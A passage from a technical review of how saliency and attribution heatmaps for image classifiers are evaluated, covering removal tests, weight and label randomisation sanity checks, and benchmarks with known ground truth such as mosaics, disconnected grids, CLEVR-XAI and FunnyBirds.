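More recent results with LRP haven't settled the matter. The August 2026 comparison by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues included LRP on several architectures, but the methods' faithfulness scores were nearly the same.

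### Noise baselines and generated paths

The choice of replacement value also occurs inside some heatmap methods. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline image to represent missing information. For a baseline $b$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

With a black baseline, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so a black ski mask receives no attribution even if the network recognises it. The images along the path are also darkened versions of the photograph, which the network may handle badly.

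Several recent methods replace the straight path with a curved one that an image generator produces, so that the steps between noise and photograph look more natural. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that this changes both the shape of the path and its starting point, from black to noise. To separate the two effects, they tested 15 methods with nine measures on ImageNet, pet photographs and flower photographs, using one convolutional network and one vision transformer.

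They first kept the generator's starting point but straightened the path. With a diffusion model as the generator, the straight path did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With a second generator, which already produced straighter paths, it did better in 10 and worse in 13. Curved paths therefore gave no consistent advantage.

Next, they shuffled the starting points, so that each photograph received noise that the generator had computed for a different one. This improved the deletion score in all 12 settings, although it should have worsened the score if the match between noise and photograph mattered. Finally, they dropped the generator and used ordinary random noise with a straight path. This beat the full generated path in 63 of 96 comparisons across both generators and lost in five.

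The best method overall simply averaged Integrated Gradients over 16 random noise images. It came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. Some of the average scores were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.280 | 0.346 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
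| Integrated Gradients, best generated path | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Integrated Gradients, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Averaging over 16 baselines takes 16 times as much computation as using one, but that alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Kavak and Wachinger used the same amount of computation on 16 different paths from a single noise image, the result was worse than averaging over 16 baselines in 40 of 48 comparisons. The improvement also fits the experiment by Hesse and colleagues, in which a noise baseline did better than a constant one under a different test.

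The study supports noise over black as a baseline, but it provides little evidence about LRP because it didn't include that method. Its removal tests also replaced pixels only with the average colour of the training images. The winning method is still complete and linear relative to its collection of baselines, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies. A good removal score doesn't guarantee that the method's pixel scores predict how the output responds to a small change in a single pixel.

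The deletion and insertion scores in the table sometimes disagree. Sensitivity analysis has the worst deletion score of all 15 methods, yet its insertion score is better than those of gradient times input and black-baseline Integrated Gradients. Deconvolution, which Kavak and Wachinger tested only on the convolutional network, had a fairly good deletion score of 0.158 but the worst insertion score, 0.117. Its heatmaps for two different classes were practically identical, with a similarity of 0.9999. Covering a picture's strongest contours apparently harms the prediction whatever the class, so a method can do well on deletion without explaining why the network chose a particular class.

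### Methods that optimise the test

A heatmap method can search directly for the heatmap with the best removal score. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into 64 regions and runs the classifier on many partly masked versions. A basic search adds one region at a time, choosing the one that most raises the probability of the class. The paper's method, TRACE, first samples whole sets of regions, keeps those that give the class the highest probability, and samples more often from the regions in them. The basic search then ranks the remaining regions.

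These searches have much higher insertion scores than the other methods in the comparison, which include gradient maps and a version of Integrated Gradients. On correctly classified images with ResNet-101, the basic search scored 0.841 and TRACE raised this to 0.848. With a larger transformer, the score rose from 0.843 to 0.868. TRACE requires roughly 3,700 runs of ResNet-101 for each image, while an LRP heatmap takes about as long as three runs.

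The searches maximise the probability of the class when only the chosen regions are visible. The insertion curve plots this same probability, so a high insertion score mainly shows that the search succeeded. On ResNet-101, TRACE improved the insertion score but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142, because it didn't optimise for deletion.

Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to draw heatmaps for a given classifier, using smooth approximations of the deletion and insertion scores as the training objective. On a vision transformer, the network's heatmaps scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion, compared with 0.186 and 0.554 for Integrated Gradients. These are averages over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. Adjusting the network to each test image for three steps improved the scores to 0.122 and 0.649. They acknowledge that both scores are only proxies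 for the quality of an explanation and depend on the replacement value.

Their heatmaps follow the outlines of objects closely, but this may be due to the drawing network rather than the classifier's use of those outlines. The drawing network contains a large vision model of its own, which can find the edges of objects without the classifier. The training objective ranks grid squares at least 8 pixels wide, so it hardly depends on exactly where an edge runs inside a square.

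Methods that query the model on masked images have some advantage beyond what they gain from matching the test. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values, the kind of average that SHAP uses. These scored 0.47 with the same replacement value as the test and 0.40 with the worst mismatched one, compared with 0.35 for LRP. Schinagl and colleagues also report that their method kept its advantage under ROAD, which they hadn't used for training. But these are all removal tests, so a weakness common to such tests would affect all of these results.

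A successful search shows that certain regions are enough to produce the label when everything else is blanked out. This doesn't prove that the network relied on those regions in the intact photograph, because other regions may also be enough. If a classifier outputs "boat" for the hull alone and also for the water alone, the search will return whichever gives the higher probability.

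## Tests that scramble the model or its training labels

Unlike removal tests, which damage the image, randomisation tests keep the image intact and destroy what the network has learned. If the heatmap stays the same afterwards, it can't have depended on what the network learned, so it can't show whether a classifier relies on the boat or the water.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

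### Replacing the weights from the output down

The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and ending with the layer that receives the pixels. After each step they recomputed the heatmaps for the same image and compared them with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, and repeated the tests with smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

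They measured the similarity of two heatmaps in three ways:

- They computed the rank correlation once with the signs of the scores and once without.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, using the average, the spread and the pattern of the scores in each patch.
- The third measure records how strongly edges run in each direction in every 16-by-16-pixel cell, which gives a histogram of gradients (HOG), and correlates the two sets of records.

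To check the scale, they compared real heatmaps with random noise, and all the measures came out very close to zero.

Sensitivity maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when no trained weights were left. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed for the same reason. Another network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

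For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, and SSIM, HOG and the unsigned rank correlation stayed fairly high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The two rank correlations can differ like this when scores change sign but keep their size. For example, if four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards, the unsigned rank correlation is 1 and the signed one is 0.2.

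The outline remains visible because both methods multiply derivatives by the pixel values. In an MNIST image where black is zero, every background pixel scores zero regardless of what the network computes, so even random derivatives produce a picture of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of derivatives.

LRP hardly featured in the study. An appendix includes the epsilon rule, but only on MNIST.

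### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with shuffled labels until the networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images. Because the shuffled labels had no connection to the images, the networks could only memorise them, and they did no better than guessing on new images.

Sensitivity maps and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps, mainly the signs of the scores changed. Someone shown only these maps could easily think the network had learned to recognise digits.

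### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. The most similar heatmaps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods that had failed the scrambling tests.

They explain the resemblance with a network that has a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, applies a ReLU at every location and adds up the results. Each pixel $p$ feeds the nine neurons in the 3-by-3 block around it, so its derivative is

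$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{pq}$$

where $N(p)$ is that block, $w_{pq}$ is the filter weight that connects the pixel to neuron $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. In a patch of plain sky, all nine neurons are in the same state, so all the pixels have the same derivative. Where the sky meets a sail, some neurons are on and others off, so the derivative changes and the edge shows up in the map. This happens even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

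When a heatmap traces a boat's outline, the outline may therefore come from the photograph and the network's convolutional design rather than from anything the network learned about boats. People also find this kind of heatmap convincing.

### Whether the images decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a heatmap can be right to stay the same after the model is scrambled. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background. A trained network uses the digit as evidence, and a random network may respond to it because everything else is blank. Both heatmaps would then correctly mark the digit. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the middle, so the same could happen there.

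In causal terms, the choice of image collection affects both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere different from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy.
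- They combined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation and plain backpropagation (sensitivity analysis) passed on all three tasks. With the combined pictures, for example, the trained network's heatmaps had positive scores only on the espresso, while a random network's had them on both pictures.

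This evidence is a set of example heatmaps from artificial tasks, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation does depend on the network. It doesn't show that the method is safe to use on an ordinary photograph, such as a single picture of a boat. On ordinary photographs, Adebayo and colleagues found nearly the same map whether or not the network had been trained.

The result also seems to conflict with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that guided backpropagation loses almost all information about the upper layers. The findings probably differ because Sixt and colleagues changed only the signal passed down from the upper layers and kept the lower layers, whereas a network trained for a new task can differ in every layer.

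Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap should depend on the model, but they worry that nearly every method may meet this requirement when the task is suitable. If so, the test can't help anyone choose between methods.

### The signal that survives randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two kinds of test that ranked heatmap methods differently. On three convolutional networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less under randomisation than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But the first group did much better when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches. Most of the researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their two main objections to randomisation tests are mathematical and don't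 depend on that stake.

The first is that noise gets the best marks. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, SSIM for a patch in maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score in the patch, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, which measures how much the two maps vary together. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero, which makes the whole expression zero. A method that ignored the network and output new random numbers each time would therefore appear as sensitive to the weights as possible. Rank correlation has the same weakness. Gradient maps are noisy because of shattered gradients, so part of their good performance may come from noise.

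Their second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower part of VGG-16 and randomised the rest, LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish but not the lake or the grass.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group contributes more is at most

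$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(10) \approx 0.03$$

The limit is weaker when the faint inputs are more numerous. With a hundred times as many of them, it rises to 0.25.

Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the originals. The network's behaviour had barely changed, so a faithful heatmap should have barely changed either. A method could therefore score better on the test only by being less faithful.

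These arguments undermine rankings based on how quickly a heatmap changes while some trained layers remain. They are a much weaker defence when every weight is random, as in the X-ray example. Binder and colleagues don't dispute the basic requirement, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the heatmap at all. They also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who helped to develop Integrated Gradients, showing that the method passes if the scores keep their signs.

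### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first reversed the order, randomising layers from the input upward. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either order, but the heatmaps changed faster in the new order. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and LRP's z-plus rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomisation from the top, now changed clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, though.

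Their "smooth" version reduces noise by averaging each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. As Binder and colleagues would predict, this made gradient methods look less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected guided backpropagation or z-plus. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the difference.

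The "efficient" version drops similarity measures altogether. It sorts a heatmap's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy, which is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and high when they spread over many:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{result} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of pixels in bin $i$, $e$ is the original heatmap and $\hat e$ is the heatmap after complete randomisation. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. The idea is that a heatmap of a random network should be more disordered.

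In this version of the test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing one of the best-known results of 2018. No method ranked first across all the networks and image collections. The heatmaps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten pass the yes-or-no test.

However, the efficient version measures entropy, which depends on how many pixels have each score but not on where those pixels are. If randomisation moved every bright pixel from the boat to the sky, the result would be zero, the same as if the heatmap had not changed. Hedström and colleagues also included random heatmaps as a control. These should rank last, but in some settings the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

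Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test behaves under small and large disturbances, with 1 as a perfect score. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the revised versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74. The revisions help a little, but no version is reliable enough to settle a close comparison. The efficient version has still been used elsewhere, for example in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates heatmaps for classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

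### LRP and transformers

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) fills the gap that the 2018 study left for LRP by randomising VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from the output down. With all of VGG-16's weights random, epsilon-rule maps still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals and a HOG similarity of 0.46. On the transformer, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ kept a rank correlation of 0.45, the highest of any method tested there. These maps depend on the weights, but a good part of their pattern doesn't come from training.

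The paper also compares the routes that relevance takes through the network, using a distance that is 0 for identical routes and 1 for routes with nothing in common. This distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was randomized and stayed near the value measured for completely random networks, even where the heatmaps remained similar. LRP's internal calculation therefore responds to the weights, but much of the difference disappears by the time relevance reaches the pixels. This is little help to users, who see only the heatmap, and the paper accepts that the heatmaps themselves fail.

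A method can also be almost completely insensitive to the upper layers. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a network into two parts with no negative weights and apply LRP to them. When they randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, the maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. One would expect this from the proof about the z-plus rule, which also concerns relevance passed down without negative weights.

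On transformers, whether a heatmap passes the test can depend entirely on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a transformer for medical images, randomised all the weights and compared several kinds of heatmap. Judged by cosine similarity, the map built into the model appeared to fail clearly, scoring 0.963 against its original. But its ranking of the patches was negatively correlated with the original ranking, and only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance.

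Cosine similarity is misleading here because the scores are all positive and fairly even. Take two unrelated maps whose scores both average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.96$$

even though they agree on nothing except the average. Integrated Gradients changed the most in the study, with a cosine similarity of 0.628, but its scores can be negative, so that number isn't directly comparable.

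Developers still use the test to validate new methods. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows that its maps break up as the attention layers of a small transformer are randomized, and concludes that the method is sensitive to the model. This is fair, but maps made of noise would look just as broken up.

### Passing this test and failing removal

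A pass shows that the heatmap depends to some extent on the weights, but not that it marks the right pixels. Reversing the ranking in every heatmap, so that the least important pixel comes first, doesn't change the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. The reversed method therefore passes whenever the original does, though a removal test would detect the reversal. Sarpong and Commey also describe the two randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

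Sensitivity analysis is especially likely to pass these tests because it computes its scores directly from the weights. In a classifier with no hidden layers, the heatmap depends only on the weights, so new random weights change it completely. But the heatmap can then give its highest score to a pixel that is already black, and replacing that pixel with black in a removal test would have no effect.

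The removal results in *Playing the Network Backward* show the same contrast on a real network, ViT-B/16. The removal score reflects how high the class score stays as the top-ranked 20% of pixels are removed, so lower is better. The plain gradient scored 8.08, the worst of the 11 configurations in the main comparison. The alpha-beta rule, whose maps had changed least under randomisation, scored 6.97, and AttnLRP was best at 6.43.

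A small change under randomisation doesn't show that a heatmap is good either. Zimmermann and Loho's LRP maps barely changed when the last three layers were randomised, but they did worse than a random ordering of the pixels on all three of the study's removal measures.

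## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

A heatmap that changes with the network's weights may still mark the wrong pixels. To detect this, experimenters can build the images, the task or the network so that they know in advance which pixels matter, then score the heatmap against those pixels.

These tests differ in how firmly the right answer is known. In some, no connection leads from certain pixels to the class score, so those pixels can't affect it. In others, the experimenters only expect the network to use certain pixels, usually because a person would. If a heatmap conflicts with that expectation, either one could be wrong.

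### Mosaics of ordinary photographs

In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) join four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, with two from the class whose score the heatmap explains and two from other classes. Each photograph is the same size as the network's training images, so only the seams differ from what the network was trained on.

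Their Focus score is the share of the heatmap's positive scores that falls on the two photographs of the target class. If $R_k$ is the sum of the positive scores in photograph $k$, and photographs 1 and 2 belong to that class,

$$F = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4}$$

A heatmap with evenly spread scores gets 0.5. On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics with VGG-16, Grad-CAM averaged 0.84, LRP 0.79, Integrated Gradients 0.56 and SmoothGrad 0.54. On ResNet-18, LRP and Grad-CAM both averaged 0.88. The comparison didn't include plain sensitivity analysis, but SmoothGrad, which averages sensitivity maps, stayed between 0.50 and 0.58 in all 12 combinations of network and image collection. LRP was less dependable when the network was less accurate. On indoor scenes, with a VGG-16 that was right 69% of the time, LRP averaged 0.60, compared with 0.82 for Grad-CAM.

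These scores rest on the assumption that evidence for a class lies mainly in photographs with that label. In mosaics of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM maps for "peacock" sometimes highlighted the round scale on the iguana's jowl, which resembles the eye-shaped spots on a peacock's feathers. One such mosaic scored 0.49, while another in which the scale was hardly visible scored 0.82. If the network does use the scale as evidence for a peacock, the heatmap is faithful despite its low score.

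Arias-Duart and colleagues accept this, and use low-scoring mosaics to look for features that two classes share. This is sensible, but they have to assume the heatmap is accurate, so they can't also use the same mosaic to test it.

Focus is also too coarse to distinguish an object from its context. If a target photograph shows a boat on water, a heatmap that highlights only the water gets the maximum score.

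*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends Focus, which ignores negative scores, with measures that count negative scores on photographs of other classes as correct. These measures don't work for methods that produce no negative scores, such as LRP with the z-plus rule in every layer.

### Grids with disconnected cells

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) guarantee which parts of the image can affect a class score instead of assuming it. They start from a similar grid of four photographs, each of which the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on its own. In the ordinary version of the test, the network processes the whole grid, so any cell can affect any class score. In one example with two kinds of dog in opposite corners, features of one dog influenced the score for the other,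 so a heatmap that marks both dogs could be right.

In the disconnected version, called DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately. Each cell also has its own final classification layers, which receive nothing from the other cells, so pixels in those cells can't affect its score, whatever the network has learned. Covering the other cells would give a weaker guarantee, because the shape and position of a covered area can still influence a prediction.

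Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. A method that marks everything resembling the class will mark both, even though only one could affect the score.

The measure was the share of positive scores that fell in the correct cell, for which chance is 0.25, using 2,000 heatmaps per method on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. On the disconnected grids, sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP all scored nearly perfectly. The design guarantees this for sensitivity analysis, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages the derivatives over the whole grid before using them to weight the feature maps.

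On the ordinary grids, LRP still did well, but the gradient methods placed positive scores outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it. Their maps may still be correct, because in a connected grid a change in another cell can alter the class score, and a derivative correctly reflects that.

In the disconnected grid, the network can't use the other cells, but the test doesn't show which pixels it uses inside the remaining one. A heatmap that scored pixels at random within that cell would pass. The ordinary grid and the mosaic are closer to normal classification, but with them we can only assume that the network relies on the cell with the matching label.

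LRP's success on disconnected grids also depends on how the network is written. Suppose the connected cell contributes 3 to a neuron, and the activations in the other cells add up to 27. Rao and colleagues insert two extra neurons that collect those activations and contribute 27 and −27, so the network's output is unchanged. But the z-plus rule ignores the negative contribution and sends 27/30, or 90%, of the relevance to cells that can't affect the score. Under the basic rule, the relevance sent through the two extra neurons cancels on its way back to the pixels.

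The example shows that z-plus relevance on a pixel doesn't prove that the pixel had any influence, though nobody is likely to build such a network by accident.

### How settings and layers change the ranking

The LRP results for mosaics and grids use the same composite, with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, z-plus in the convolutional layers and $z^{\mathcal B}$ in the layer that receives the pixels. Rao and colleagues also replaced z-plus with the gamma rule and varied $\gamma$. At the pixels, LRP located the correct cell poorly with values up to 0.01, but did well on both networks with 0.1 and 0.25. Changing $\gamma$ alone could therefore make LRP look like one of the best methods or one of the weaker ones.

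They suggest that this happens because rules that favour positive contributions preserve the sign of the relevance from the last convolutional layer down to the pixels. If relevance at that layer is positive mainly in the correct cell, the heatmap will also be positive mainly there. The good result then depends largely on the last few layers, and the heatmap leaves out negative contributions from the layers below. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that the upper layers of such a composite control the strength of whole regions but not the fine detail.

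Results also depend on the layer at which a method stops. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network above the last convolutional layer and treats everything below as fixed preprocessing. Sensitivity analysis and LRP normally continue down to the pixels, which is harder. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods at the same layers, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input improved steadily toward the last convolutional layer, where they were about as good as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly except near that layer, while LRP did well at every layer. These trends held across seven convolutional networks.

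Blurring a map can have a similar effect to choosing a later layer. On VGG-19, a blur 257 pixels wide raised the scores of pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps above those of final-layer Grad-CAM. The whole grid is only 448 pixels wide, so a map this blurred can identify the correct cell but not an object's outline.

Blurring also helped gradient times input on VGG-19, but not on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalisation, which centres activations around zero and so makes the signs of their contributions almost random. Blurring didn't help on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation either, which supports their explanation.

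### Questions about rendered objects

Small objects are a harder target than a quarter of an image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 geometric objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The rendering software records which pixels belong to each object. The network correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions, each of which concerns a single object.

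They use two measures. If $G$ is the set of pixels on the target object, $K$ is their number and $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the heatmap, then

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}$$

Mass accuracy is the share of the total score on the object, so a few extreme pixels elsewhere can lower it a lot. Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels. The averages for correctly answered simple questions were:

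| Method | Mass on the target | Mass on any object | Rank accuracy for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The exact outlines don't guarantee that the network used the target. For questions about shape, it could also have used shadows, which lie outside the outlines. We can be most confident that it used the target on questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. On those questions, mass accuracy was 0.87 for LRP and 0.49 for sensitivity analysis, almost the same as before.

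Sensitivity analysis put about a third of its scores on the empty surface. Changing the surface might affect the answer, as with the empty street in the scooter picture, but the surface isn't evidence for that answer. Much of LRP's advantage came from small or partly hidden objects. When the target covered more than 1,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels, mass accuracy was 0.91 for LRP and 0.82 for sensitivity analysis.

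Grad-CAM came first in many of the mosaic tests but last here, probably mostly because the targets here are smaller. Its map is too coarse to fit a small sphere, though it can locate a target that fills a quarter of the image. For the larger targets, its rank accuracy rose to 0.55, the same as that of sensitivity analysis. Its poor average therefore contradicts its good performance in the randomisation tests less directly than Arras and colleagues suggest.

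Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that scored highest on this benchmark, so all these numbers are best cases. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but 0.27 with black, which would put it below sensitivity analysis. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its developers recommend.

The best way of combining the three colour values for mass accuracy involved squaring them, which gives strong scores more weight. For example, if the only scores are 3 for a pixel on the object and 1 for a pixel off it, squaring raises the object's share from 75% to 90%. LRP's 0.85 is therefore not the object's share of the class score.

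The best version of LRP used the z-plus rule in all hidden layers and the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule at the pixels. Using the epsilon rule in every layer gave very poor results. Using it only in the last three layers, as is usually advised for image classifiers, worked as well as the best version or slightly worse. Samek, one of the three researchers, helped develop LRP, but they tuned every method, which made the comparison fairer than tuning LRP alone would have.

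There is good reason to doubt that the success of z-plus carries over to ordinary classifiers. In this network, the question changes the activations in the hidden layers, so the evidence for different questions differs well before the output. Arras and colleagues point out that an image classifier, by contrast, detects much the same features whatever the class, and only the last layer turns them into separate class scores. A rule that depends little on the last layers could therefore pick out the cyan sphere but fail to show why a classifier scored "husky" above "shih-tzu".

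The best rule may also differ between networks. In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri reported that a version of the alpha-beta rule whose weights vary with each neuron's activation had the highest removal score on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

### Birds with removable parts

An experimenter can also measure what the network uses. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) invented 50 bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They render the birds by computer, so they can produce the same picture without the beak and record how much the class score falls.

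This avoids two problems of ordinary removal tests. The new picture has no hole in it, and the network is familiar with such pictures because half of its training images had parts removed at random. When the remaining parts fitted several species, all of those species counted as correct during training.

Hesse and colleagues add up the heatmap's scores on each part and compare the order of the parts with the order of the measured drops. If $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation, their score is $(1+\bar\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The table includes RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and combines the resulting scores:

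| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| LRP for transformers | not tested | not tested | 0.74 |

Grad-CAM scores highest on VGG-16 but is barely better than gradient times input on ResNet-50, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another. Even the best result, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods are better at finding important areas than at showing how important each one is.

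The benchmark doesn't include plain sensitivity analysis. It also has no separate LRP entry for the convolutional networks, although the gradient times input scores for those networks also apply to LRP's basic rule. The LRP version for transformers did much better than gradient times input, but it also uses derivatives of the attention weights, so the result can't be attributed to LRP alone.

That version also did well on a test of whether the heatmap depends on the class. For each bird, Hesse and colleagues chose two other species that each shared two different parts with it, and checked whether the heatmap for each species favoured that species' parts. The LRP version scored 0.95 and gradient times input 0.67. Guessing would score 0.5, and a method that gave every class the same map couldn't do better than that.

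Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the drops by removing one part at a time treats the parts as if they acted separately, which may not be true. The single-patch removal test has the same limitation.

The experiment also confirms that these networks use the bird. In at least 99% of cases with the three standard networks, removing a background object lowered the class score by less than 5%. But the background objects were placed at random, so using them could not help a network identify the species. Using real photographs as backgrounds hardly changed the results, because the networks learned to ignore them. Boats on water are a harder case, because the water does predict the label.

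### Making a planted feature the only clue

An experimenter who plants a shortcut in the training images knows where it is but not whether the network uses it, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. In an earlier test of this kind, the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird, and the correct heatmap was supposed to mark only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those pictures, it was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so no one could be sure that a heatmap marking only the background was correct.

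Their solution is to make the original content useless. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise. They then plant a feature, such as a watermark, according to the new label. Without the planted feature, no network can expect an accuracy above

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is 50%, the same as guessing. A network that ignored the watermark would have less than one chance in $10^{43}$ of classifying at least 95% of 200 test images correctly. A network that does this well must be using the watermark.

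A missing feature can also be evidence. If only one class has a watermark in the corner, an empty corner identifies the other class, and a faithful heatmap should mark that corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every area where a feature could have appeared, in images with and without it.

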